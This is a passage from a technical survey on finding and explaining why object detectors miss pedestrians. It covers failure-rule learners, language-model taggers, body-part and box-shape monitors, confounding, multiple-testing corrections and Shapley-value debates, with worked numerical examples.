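A covering algorithm keeps only the best condition at each step, so it can miss two conditions that matter only together. HiBug2 checks every combination that covers enough objects, but this produces far too many rules to read. Chen and colleagues found 4,808 rules for the detector YOLOv8 using 2,481 street photographs of cars and pedestrians. Many of these rules overlap, and some probably fit only by chance.

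HiBug2 selects combinations for which the average IoU is at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average, so its rules are not strictly about misses either. If the overall average is 0.8, a combination qualifies when the detector misses a quarter of the people and boxes the rest as well as usual. It also qualifies when every box has an IoU of 0.6, even though none of those people would count as missed at the usual threshold.

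Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the combinations for four detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. Three of the detectors were trained on everyday photographs and YOLOv8 on street scenes, so a shared gap in the training data is unlikely to explain the overlap. Most of these rules probably describe people and cars that are hard for any detector to find. The rules that only one detector has are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what is wrong with it.

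### What wrong tags do to a miss rate

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely matter because they hardly change a group's average. This is reasonable if wrong tags are very rare. When they are more common, the errors don't cancel out, because they mix people who meet the condition with people who don't.

The invented detector misses 60 of 300 people in dark images and 40 of 700 in bright ones. Suppose a model tags darkness correctly for 80% of the people in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to which people the detector misses. It then tags 240 people from dark images and 140 from bright ones as "dark".

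| | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really dark | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Really bright | 700 | 40 | 5.7% |
| Tagged "dark" | 380 | 48 + 8 = 56 | 14.7% |
| Tagged "bright" | 620 | 12 + 32 = 44 | 7.1% |

Both measured rates are closer to the 10% average than the true rates are. The lift of "dark" falls from 2 to about 1.5, so a search that requires a lift of at least 1.6 would discard the rule.

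Gannamaneni and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS correct for this in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They tag each person with CLIP and check 60 images per tag by hand to estimate how often the tag is right. Let m₁ and m₂ be the measured miss rates of people tagged "dark" and "bright", and p₁ and p₂ the shares of those tags that are right. Then

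true miss rate in the dark = (m₁ × p₂ − m₂ × (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

In the example, p₁ is 240/380, or 0.632, and p₂ is 560/620, or 0.903. The formula gives (14.7% × 0.903 − 7.1% × 0.368) / 0.535, which is the true 20%. If p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, the tags carry no information about darkness and the formula divides by zero. The method discards rules for which the sum is close to 1.

The formula works only if the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is doubtful because the same dim, cluttered image can confuse both. Suppose the 60 people in dark images whom the tagger wrongly tags "bright" include 30 of the misses, rather than 12. The people tagged "dark" then include 30 + 8 = 38 misses out of 380, or 10%, and those tagged "bright" include 62 out of 620, also 10%. Darkness seems to make no difference, and the corrected figure is also 10%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found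 that such dependence occurs. Their full equation has extra terms for it, but estimating them takes so much manual work that the algorithm leaves them out.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the simpler correction on photographs of celebrities that humans had labeled for attributes such as hats and beards. The image classifier in the test should have answered "person" but often failed when someone wore a hat. For the top seven conditions on the corrected list, the correction reduced the average error in the failure rates from 16 percentage points to 10. The corrected rate was too high in six of the seven cases. The researchers consider this the safer error, though it could also lead engineers to work on a weakness that is smaller than it looks.

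The results for pedestrians show that the correction can be fragile. The team removed small pedestrians, who are hard to tag and whose size would have dominated the results. The detector Faster R-CNN missed 5.7% of the rest. The worst rule was "not blurry and partly hidden", with a corrected miss rate of 22.1%. The five worst rules all included "not blurry", which is odd, since a sharp image should make a person easier to find.

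The hand check gives a reason for doubt. Only 48% of the people tagged "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those tagged "blurry" were blurry. The formula divides by the sum of these two shares minus 1, or 0.19, which magnifies small differences about fivefold. The published figures imply that the detector missed roughly 6% to 7% of the people tagged "not blurry" and 4% to 5% of the others. The correction raises the first figure to 12.6%. The 48% and 71% shares each have a margin of about 6 points because each is based on 60 images. If both shares were 6 points higher, the corrected rate would be about 10%, and if both were 6 points lower, it would be about 25%.

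CLIP's tagging mistakes and the detector's misses may also be linked. For example, CLIP might tag a person as sharp because a parked car in front of them has a crisp outline, and the same car would make the person harder to detect. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models probably tag more accurately. Accuracy also varies by tag, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found others that were much more reliable, such as "adult" at 95%. A report of such rules should therefore give each tag's accuracy next to the miss rate.

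### Whole statements instead of tags

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object that tags can't express how things in an image relate. In their example, a person partly hides a bicycle. Separate tags for "partly hidden" and "person in the image" can't show that the person is hiding the bicycle, the same problem as with the people behind vans earlier. Inductive logic programming solves this with variables. The team at Apple instead tests whole sentences written by a language model.

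The sentences come from two sources. The first is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and lists situations in which a detector might miss a bicycle, mistake something else for one or confuse it with another class. "Bicycle lying on the ground" is a typical result. The second source is a vision-language model's descriptions of marked regions in a sample of the images. A language model extracts recurring details from them, such as "hidden by a person" or "hidden by a car", merges those with the same meaning and turns them into sentences.

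The next step is to decide which objects each statement applies to. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the image, the coordinates of one box and the statement, and has to answer yes or no. For a missed person, the box is the one the annotators drew, so the method doesn't need any output from the detector. For a false detection, it is the detector's own box, which means that GH-ESD can also explain the errors that a table with one row per person leaves out. Before answering, the model computes a number z for each possible word, and the method turns two of these into a matching score:

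score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If z is 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.88. Asking the model to state a number directly worked about half as well.

A cut-off, such as 0.5, turns each statement into an ordinary rule that engineers could judge by its precision. GH-ESD instead tests whether objects that fit a statement better fail more often, which Zhang and colleagues reason should happen if the condition really causes failures. They sort the objects with scores above 0.5, move a window along the list and fit a straight line to score and error inside each window. They keep the statement if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2. This test is meant to filter out statements that the model matched to the wrong objects.

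This test can reject a useful rule. If a detector misses 60% of the people who fit a statement, whether their score is 0.6 or 0.95, the miss rate is very high but does not change with the score. Something similar may have happened with "very distant cars", which GH-ESD rejected because the errors showed no consistent trend, even though distance was among the better predictors of misses in the studies of street scenes. The vision-language model may be no surer that a car is very distant at 150 metres than at 80.

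The test could also accept poor rules, because the steepest of many windows may be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter version with a significance test, and the F1 score barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. However, they measured this on a benchmark from which they had removed most of the errors that could make a window steep by chance.

### Right images under the wrong description

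To build the GESD benchmark, the team ran four detectors on more than 12,000 photographs and pooled the errors. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 21 conditions for detection, such as "closed umbrella missed" and "dumpster mistaken for a truck". Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that met each condition. For everything else, the team replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer, so the only errors left are those that fit one of the conditions. Every error therefore has a known category, as with planted failures, but these errors are real.

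The main measure, precision at 10, is how many of the 10 objects that best match a discovered statement belong to the researchers' category. For HiBug2, Zhang and colleagues ran the original procedure with two newer language models.

| Objects counted | GH-ESD | HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| First 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| First 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

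Two older methods scored about 0.3 for the first 10. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 is smaller for missed objects (0.79 against 0.72) than for false boxes (0.64 against 0.51), probably because many false boxes involve things that look like something else, such as a statue's face or a trailer that resembles a truck, and it is hard to think of tags for those.

Only one of the 21 conditions, people inside cars, is about missed people. GH-ESD's best match for it was the statement "out of focus person", and 9 of the 10 people who best fitted this statement were in cars. This is one of the better results by the benchmark's measure, but the statement would lead an engineer to collect blurred photographs of pedestrians, when the detector needs more photographs of people in cars. Precision at 10 measures which images a statement picks out, not whether it names the right condition, so it has the same flaw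 that Johnson and colleagues found in judging groups of images by how well a description fits them.

Zhang and colleagues compared the wording separately by asking a language model whether each discovered statement meant the same as one of the researchers' conditions. This was true of 74% of GH-ESD's 102 statements, which together matched 90% of the conditions. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and these matched 71% of the conditions. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also generated GH-ESD's statements, so the comparison may be biased towards them. Even so, GH-ESD's list is short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon, while HiBug2's is too long to read in practice.

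Precision at 10 was 0.62 with only statements from the language model's general knowledge, 0.21 with only statements derived from the images, and 0.73 with both. Most of the success therefore comes from knowing what usually makes objects hard to detect. However, a list written before anyone has looked at the detector is less likely to include a weakness specific to its training data, such as the street-scene detectors' failure to detect sitting children.

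A retraining experiment seems to support the statements. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched the statement "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%. Ordinary retraining on the same photographs reached only 28.6%, but it used one-fifth the learning rate, which could account for much of the difference. Repeating the weighted training with the extra weight on randomly chosen images would show how much the statement contributed.

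Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, raise a more basic objection to all these methods, that the explanation comes from a second model with no information about how the first one reached its answer. They work with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a photograph of a mole, and then compute the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE groups the misclassified images by their concept predictions. It then changes one predicted concept at a time to find which concepts determine an image's group, and describes the failure with those concepts.

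The words in such a description are part of the classifier's own calculation, so no outside model can mislabel them. But CB-SLICE does not cover detectors, and the detectors discussed here have no concept layer. To use the method on missed people, engineers would have to build a detector that uses concepts such as "head visible" and "upright" to decide whether a region contains a person, and train it on images labeled with those concepts. The resulting descriptions would explain the new detector's misses, not those of the detector already in the car.

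## Rules about people that expose a detector's errors

The rules in the earlier cases describe when a detector fails, and researchers learn them from its past failures. Other rules describe people. For example, arms belong to people, so if a system finds an arm where its detector has drawn no person, the detector has probably missed someone. Such a rule doesn't require a record of past failures, and a violation shows where in a specific image the detector probably made an error.

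### Body parts without a person

Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, built a monitor on this idea. It receives boxes for people and boxes for eight kinds of body part: heads, torsos, hands, feet, and upper and lower arms and legs. It reports a likely miss if there is a part t such that, for every person box d,

area of overlap between d and t < α × area of t

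If α is 0.5 and a head fills 400 pixels, a person box must cover at least 200 of them. IoU would not work here, because a 400-pixel head inside a perfect 4,000-pixel person box has an IoU of only 0.1. The reverse comparison, with its own threshold, finds likely false detections, which are person boxes that contain no body part.

The team compared three monitors. The first uses another, independently trained person detector and reports a miss when only that detector finds someone. The second uses a separate detector for body parts. In the third, a single detector learns people and parts together. The table shows the results on 11,691 COCO photographs. An alert counts as correct if the monitored detector missed at least one person in the image.

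| Detector | Source of the alerts | Images with a miss | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | second person detector | 3,885 | 373 | 55 |
| FCOS | separate part detector | 3,885 | 1,698 | 495 |
| FCOS | joint training | 3,834 | 1,982 | 355 |
| YOLOX | second person detector | 3,221 | 646 | 110 |
| YOLOX | separate part detector | 3,221 | 1,283 | 228 |
| YOLOX | joint training | 3,165 | 1,422 | 274 |
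| Cascade R-CNN | second person detector | 3,903 | 132 | 20 |
| Cascade R-CNN | separate part detector | 3,903 | 1,651 | 440 |
| Cascade R-CNN | joint training | 3,975 | 2,069 | 475 |

A second person detector is rarely wrong when it raises an alert, but it catches only 3% to 20% of the images where the main detector misses someone. This is presumably because detectors trained for the same task on the same photographs tend to miss the same people. Separate part detectors catch 40% to 44% of these images, and joint training raises this to 45% to 52%, so even the best monitor gives no warning for nearly half of them.

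This is well below the study's headline claim that body parts reduce missed people by a factor of up to nine. Schwaiger and colleagues got that figure from a count by person. They took the number of missed people that the monitor found and subtracted the number of "ghost" body parts, which belong to nobody. The difference was up to nine times as large with body parts as with a second person detector.

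The detectors in the test were also weak. They were trained on 13,483 photographs and reached an average precision of only 27% to 43% on COCO at an IoU of 0.5. The part detector's advantage was smallest for YOLOX, the best of the three. A better detector would probably miss mainly people whose parts are also hard to find, so the monitor might catch a smaller share of its misses.

The alerts for false detections were much less useful. With joint training, FCOS drew a false box in 943 images, and the monitor raised 54 correct alerts and 49 wrong ones. One likely reason is that a badly placed box on a real person still contains body parts. Joint training itself helped more, cutting the number of images with a false box by 36% to 46%, but it hardly changed the number with a miss.

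The rule can miss errors in crowds because it doesn't check whose body part a box covers. If a detector finds an adult but misses the child standing in front, the adult's box covers the child's head and arms, so the monitor reports no error. Counting the heads inside each box might help.

### Body parts read from inside the network

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) use the person detector's internal outputs to find body parts. For each of five parts (eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles), they attach a small model to one of the detector's inner layers, leaving the detector unchanged. At each position in the image, the model takes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

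This could work because a network's inner layers may respond to an arm even when the network detects no person. In most of the misses that Miller and colleagues examined, the detector placed a box well but scored it as background, so earlier layers may well have contained some evidence of the person.

The next step is to check the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" at every pixel. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true. Let a be the truth value of "this pixel shows a body part", and b the truth value of "this pixel belongs to a detected person", which is the detection score inside a person box and 0 outside. In one version of fuzzy logic,

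truth of "if body part, then person" = 1 − a + ab

alarm = 1 − truth = a × (1 − b)

A pixel with a = 0.9 gives an alarm of 0.9 outside any person box and 0.18 inside a box with a score of 0.8. Ordinary logic would first round each value to true or false, so an arm with a = 0.45 would raise no alarm. To get one number for the whole image, the team averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head, and takes the highest average.

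For the detector EfficientDet D1, the monitor's reported recall is at least 98% at a precision of at least 60%. This may be little better than raising an alarm on every image. The published scores suggest that around 58% of the images were faulty, meaning they contained a sizeable missed area, so an alarm on every image would have a precision of about 58% and a recall of 100%. For Mask R-CNN, a larger detector, about 28% of the images were faulty, and the monitor's best F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for an alarm on every image. A stricter setting for EfficientDet is more informative. At least 95% of its alarms were right, although they covered only about a tenth of the faulty images.

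The monitor did better at locating errors within an image. A pixel on a missed person had a higher alarm value than a pixel elsewhere about 83% to 85% of the time, though many of the other pixels were plain background. Fuzzy logic made little difference once the alarm threshold suited the data, raising EfficientDet's best F1 score only from 0.749 to 0.755.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", to find false boxes. It ranked false boxes above correct ones about 93% of the time for Mask R-CNN and usually more often for EfficientDet. But only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false, so precision was low and the best F1 scores were 0.25 and 0.12.

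In the worst violations, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. Engineers could add "face partly hidden" to a failure-rule learner's input table and measure how often a partly hidden face leads to a miss.

### Boxes with an unlikely size or shape

A program can infer the rules from labelled data, so people don't have to write them by hand. In *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a template such as "if the object is a person, then the height of its box divided by its width lies between two bounds". The program fills in bounds that hold for 98% of the people in the training data.

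The rules for street scenes use six properties of a box: its width, height, area, ratio of height to width, horizontal centre and lower edge. Each property gives one rule per class. Each ordered pair of properties gives another, for which the program sorts the objects into four groups by the first property and finds bounds for the second within each group. That makes 6 + 30 = 36 rules per class, or 252 for seven classes.

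One of the rules for people links the area of a box to its position. On a level street, someone close to the camera looks larger and stands lower in the image. For the largest boxes, with an area of about 47,800 pixels or more, the lower edge must be between 407 and 764 pixels from the top of the image. A box of 50,000 pixels whose lower edge is 350 pixels from the top violates the rule, because a person that large should be standing lower.

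Of the predictions that violate this rule, 92% are errors, a precision high enough for an alarm. However, Naik and colleagues do not report the rule's recall (the share of all errors it catches) or the base rate of errors among the detector's boxes, so its lift is also unknown. They present the rule as an example from a search for the rules most closely associated with errors, so the other 251 rules may be much less precise.

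Using all the rules at once would cause many false alarms. Each rule excludes about 2% of real objects by design. If the 36 rules for people were independent, a correctly boxed person would violate at least one 52% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁶). The real figure is lower because the properties are closely related, but engineers would still need to select rules or require several violations before raising an alarm.

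The bounds also depend on the camera. Naik and colleagues learned them from 855 photographs in KITTI, a German driving dataset, and counted violations by a detector trained on KITTI. The detector averaged 7.8 violations per image on other KITTI photographs, 15.3 on Cityscapes (other German streets), and 16.2 on Cityscapes with artificial rain. These counts don't follow the detector's accuracy. Violations nearly doubled from KITTI to Cityscapes, although mean average precision rose from 44% to 56%. Adding artificial rain lowered mean average precision to 25% but hardly changed the number of violations. Many of the extra violations on Cityscapes may therefore come from correct boxes, since a different camera height or resolution can push these outside bounds measured in pixels.

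### Why a missing box violates nothing

All 252 rules begin with "if the object is a car", "if the object is a person" and so on. When the detector returns no box, no rule applies, so an empty result for a crowded pavement satisfies all of them. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses the network's internal activity to estimate the probability of an error for each predicted box, and has to leave out misses because they have no box. The body-part rule starts from the part instead, so it can apply where there is no person box.

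A box that breaks a rule can still be an indirect sign of a missed person. Naik and colleagues show a box that covers almost two people but counts as correct. Suppose two people stand side by side, each 45 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws one box 86 pixels wide around most of both. Its IoU with the first person is 45/86, or 0.52, so that person counts as detected. Its IoU with the second is 41/90, or 0.46, so that person counts as missed. The box is only 1.16 times as tall as it is wide, so near the bottom of the image it would violate a learned rule that requires a ratio above 1.20.

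### Compared with learned failure rules

| | Learned failure rule | Body-part rule | Rule about boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | the detector's hits and misses, with attributes | labelled body parts | labelled boxes |
| Can warn of | conditions in which misses are common | a likely miss at a particular place | a suspicious box |
| Breaks when | the conditions are new | the system misses the parts too | there is no box, or the person has an unusual shape |

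Unlike rules about anatomy or box sizes, which can stay the same, failure rules have to be relearned for each new detector. But they can warn of misses in a dark image where no body part is recognisable.

Rules that describe a detector's errors can still be poor at predicting them. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learned fuzzy rules from weather, type of street, time of day and image quality. They excluded the two worst groups of conditions and tested the rules as a monitor on the remaining images. The detector missed an object in about 41% of these. The monitor flagged 3% of the images and was right about 55% of them, so it caught only about 4% of the images with a miss. A decision tree flagged 40% of the images but was right only 48% of the time, little better than the 41% expected from random alarms.

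A body-part monitor's performance depends on which parts remain visible when a detector misses someone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that at a score cut-off of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. This is fairly encouraging for such a monitor, since someone whose legs are behind a parked car may still have a visible head and shoulders. Distance and darkness are worse because they make every part harder to find.

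Both kinds of rule about people may work poorly for wheelchair users. *WheelPose* (2024) shows wheelchair users whom a standard model did not detect until the researchers trained it further on synthetic images. Models that locate body joints also often failed when the person turned away and the chair hid the body. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) tested several such models on wheelchair users, and knees, ankles and heads were the hardest points for all of them to locate. A part detector could well have the same difficulties, and would then give no warning when the person detector missed a wheelchair user.

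If the detector does find them, a rule about box shape may flag the correct box as an error. Someone in a wheelchair seen from the side might have a box 100 pixels wide and 110 tall, a height-to-width ratio of 1.10. The bounds leave out about 1% of people at each end, so the rule will still hold for 98% of people even if it excludes an entire group that makes up less than 1% of the training data. Crouching children and people lying on the road could have the same problem. A system that deletes every box that violates a rule would turn some correct detections into misses. It is safer to use violations only to request a second look.

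### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines learned error rules with the fact that one object can't belong to two classes. Each of several models has its own rules for withdrawing doubtful predictions. An algorithm then keeps as many of the remaining predictions as it can while limiting contradictions between models. On simulated aerial images, the F1 score was on average 13.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best single model. Using several models can recover an object that one of them missed, but not one that they all missed.

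A 2026 follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, replaces the handwritten conditions in the error rules with distances between a detection's internal representation and stored examples. Engineers no longer have to think of conditions, but they also can't tell what went wrong by reading the rule.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses physics instead of anatomy. It calculates the radar echo that a vehicle with the predicted position, size and direction should produce, and compares this with the measured echo. Because the calculation starts from a predicted vehicle, it can't reveal a missed one either.

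Other monitors predict misses directly but don't produce readable rules. *LFA* (2026) trains a network on the detector's internal activity to recognise images in which the detector has missed at least one object. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) identifies images with missed people by comparing the activity of the detector YOLOv8 with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image when the two disagree. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector's recall for people in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. As with the drone monitor, this doesn't count the people in rejected images. In bad weather the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%, and in cartoons recall reached only 19.3%. The monitor must also run both networks on every image, and its alarm doesn't show where the missed person is or why the detector missed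 them.

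## Whether a rule describes the detector, the data or the world

When a rule learner produces "if dark, then missed", it has found that misses were more common in the rows of one table marked "dark". An engineer will probably read the rule as a stronger claim, that darkness makes the detector miss people. At least five different facts could produce the pattern in the table, and each needs its own evidence.

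| What the rule may describe | What would have to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-in model | The model fitted to the detector's results predicts misses in the dark | Queries to the stand-in model |
| The labelling | People in the dark fall just short of a threshold for a hit | The pattern disappears at another threshold |
| The test sample | Among these people, the detector missed more in the dark | A count |
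| The detector | It finds a person in good light and misses the same person in the dark | Images that differ only in light |
| The world | People in the dark are hard for any system to detect | Failures by unrelated detectors, other sensors or human observers |

Kim and colleagues got their rules by querying a random forest, so the rules described only the forest until tests on new images confirmed that they also held for the detector.

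Even when the detector does respond to light, the score cut-off can determine which people are labelled as missed. Suppose the detector gives people scores of about 0.7 by day and 0.4 in the dark. With a cut-off of 0.5 it misses everyone in the dark, and with a cut-off of 0.3 it finds them all. The engineer could remove the failure without retraining by lowering the cut-off for dark images, but this would produce more false boxes.

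It is harder to separate the detector from the world, as Hagn and Grau tried to do with their visibility classifier.

### A night rule without an effect of night

Suppose a detector misses 30% of people who are far away and 5% of people nearby, both by day and at night. The test set has 200 people at night and 800 by day, with 160 far away in each group.

| | Far away | Nearby | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
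| Night | 48 of 160 missed (30%) | 2 of 40 missed (5%) | 50 of 200 missed (25%) |
| Day | 48 of 160 missed (30%) | 32 of 640 missed (5%) | 80 of 800 missed (10%) |

Darkness has no effect on this detector, yet its miss rate is 25% at night and 10% by day. Distance is a confounder because it affects whether the detector misses people and is also correlated with the time of day. A significance test does not reveal the confounding. The chi-squared value for night and misses is about 32, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, and collecting more photographs on the same roads would only raise it.

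"If night, then missed" is still a correct description of the test set, and it would work as an alarm on similar roads. It would fail in a town centre where only 40 of 200 people at night are far away. The detector would miss 20 of the 200, or 10%, which is no worse than by day on the original roads. The rule would not help guide repairs anywhere, because brighter headlights would not prevent any of these misses.

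A rule learner with a distance column would avoid the mistake, provided the distances were accurate. "Far away" has a precision of 30% and "night" has 25%, and adding "night" to "far away" leaves the precision at 30%. But if the recorded distance is wrong for one person in five, at random, half of the people recorded as nearby at night are really far away. The detector misses 17.5% of the people recorded as nearby at night and 6.5% of those recorded as nearby by day. An engineer who compared only people recorded as nearby would wrongly conclude that darkness nearly triples the miss rate.

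Extra columns can also hide a real cause. If darkness leads to misses by lowering the contrast between a person and the background, a comparison of people with equal contrast will show no effect of darkness. A rule learner with a contrast column might therefore drop "dark", although switching on a street lamp would help. Engineers can't tell from the table alone whether contrast is a rival explanation or how darkness causes the misses, so they need to know how images form.

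### Chance and selection

The invented rule "small and dark" covers 80 people, of whom the detector missed 48. Another 80 people would have given a slightly different precision. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 48 of 80 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 70%, assuming the people are independent. If they come from 20 photographs with four people in each, and outcomes within a photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 people provide only as much information as 80/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 32, independent people. The interval widens to about 43% to 75%.

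Confidence intervals also assume that someone chose the rule before looking at the data, whereas a learning algorithm reports the best of many candidates. Among 500 candidate rules that are unrelated to misses, about 25 will pass a test at the 5% level. If the search also includes 20 rules that do predict misses and all of them pass, more than half of the roughly 45 accepted rules will be unrelated to misses.

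If many useless rules are tested, the best of them will look quite good by chance. Suppose the detector misses 10% of people and each of 500 useless rules covers 80 people. A typical rule will cover 8 misses, but the best will cover about 17. Its lift is 2.1, which would drop to about 1 on new people.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 500 candidates, each rule has to pass at 0.01% instead of 5%, which raises the chi-squared threshold from 3.84 to about 15. "Small and dark", at 241.5, would pass easily. But the correction also rejects many weaker but genuine rules, so engineers may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the 500 rules by p-value (how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme), finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 5% × k/500, and accepts the first k rules.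 This keeps the expected share of useless rules among those accepted to about 5%.

Both corrections need a complete count of the candidates, including the thresholds and attributes that engineers tried by hand and abandoned. Searching one part of the data and testing a few finished rules on the other is often simpler. Five finished rules then require correcting for only five tests, however many candidates the search covered. But once engineers revise a rule because of its held-out result, the held-out data is no longer an independent test, and they need new images.

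Testing a rule on new images from the same roads protects only against patterns that arose by chance. The night rule in the confounding example would pass every such test.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about the same distinction in connection with Shapley values, the method behind the attribute rankings for street scenes. The disagreement is over what a model predicts when only some attributes are known. The observational version fills in the unknown attributes with values that are typical of cases with the known ones. The interventional version breaks this link and draws the unknown attributes from the data as a whole. For a model f and a set S of known attributes with values x, the two predictions are

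observational: E[f(X), given that X has the values x on S]

interventional: E[f(X), after setting X to the values x on S]

This can matter a lot, as in the confounding example, when a model predicts misses from distance alone and a person is far away at night.

| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 13% | 13% |
| Only "night" known | 25% | 13% |
| Only "far away" known | 30% | 30% |
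| Both known | 30% | 30% |
| Credit for "night" | 6 points | 0 points |
| Credit for "far away" | 11 points | 17 points |

The observational version of Shapley values gives "night" credit because night makes "far away" more likely, even though the model does not use the time of day. Critics consider this a fault. Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible cases, such as a person 80 metres away who fills the whole image. Some have concluded that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models at all.

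Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version is right for a different purpose. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug cares about the patients rather than one fitted model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

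They tested both cases. For the loans, they trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's attributes by Shapley value, and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because an attribute's interventional value in a linear model is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the attribute is set to the average.

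In the more informative gene experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that keeps only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking, because it assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had dropped. A model that spreads its weight over correlated genes did about as well with interventional values, and fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

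An explanation that is true to the data can still be wrong about the world. In the table above, the observational version gives a third of the credit to "night", which has no effect on anything. Spreading credit can help researchers draw up a list of genes to test in the laboratory, but they still have to run the tests to find out which genes matter.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to close this gap using knowledge about causes. It distinguishes a chain, in which one attribute affects another, from a confounder that affects both. With a confounder, the Shapley values are the same as if the correlation were ignored, so "night" would get no credit. In a chain, an attribute can also get credit for its indirect effect, as darkness should if it causes misses by lowering contrast. The engineer has to supply the causal structure, but may not know it.

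*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate over which version to use, and adds that the links between attributes, which the observational version depends on, are difficult to estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and compares the two versions on prediction tasks from the US census.

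What a rule about a detector describes depends partly on how engineers obtained it. A rule learned directly from a table of hits and misses is true to the data, including its correlations. A rule that Anchors finds by varying attributes independently and querying a random forest is closer to the interventional version, but it is true to the forest. Neither rule is automatically true to the detector, because a detector receives pixels rather than attributes. For instance, one of the most precise rules that Kim and colleagues found includes a condition on a map coordinate, which no detector receives as input. To learn what the detector responds to, someone has to change the scene or the image.

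### Failures that no system could avoid

A rule can describe real failures without revealing a fault in the system. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Chandar and colleagues study this problem in systems unrelated to vision. One is an aircraft autopilot that should reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. Automatic tests produce many failures, but in some of them the nose points down and the engine has almost no power, so no autopilot could succeed. Jodat and colleagues call these failures spurious.

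One team's method generates many test inputs, runs some of them, predicts the results of the others with fitted models, and learns if-then rules from the run and predicted results. Across 16 test problems, the rules predicted failures with an average precision of 72% and recall of 88%. To look for spurious failures, the team kept only rules with 100% precision and checked whether each described an impossible task. For the autopilot, 47 of the 56 rules did, according to the aircraft's handbook. The other nine may describe real faults or further impossible tasks.

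The second system shares out network capacity so that video calls run smoothly. An expert with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules as descriptions of an overloaded network. The expert could not have estimated one rule's limit on the combined traffic in three classes. Inspecting the source code then confirmed that these three classes have priority over the others.

The equivalent for a person detector would be "if 98% of the body is hidden, then missed". Annotators labelling a video may mark a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van because they saw the same pedestrian a second earlier. A precision close to 100% is therefore a reason to check the images before concluding that the rule describes the detector.

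A detector has no handbook, so engineers must use its operational design domain to separate faults from impossible tasks. They should write it before they see the rules, or they will be tempted to classify every embarrassing failure as an impossible task. Spurious failures can still be dangerous. Jodat and colleagues point out that systems need safeguards against invalid inputs. Similarly, a car that cannot see a child behind a van should slow down when it passes the van.

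### When synthetic and real images give different rules

Narteni asks whether synthetic images are wrong or have revealed new factors when they produce different rules from real images. Either is possible, and sometimes the real images are misleading.

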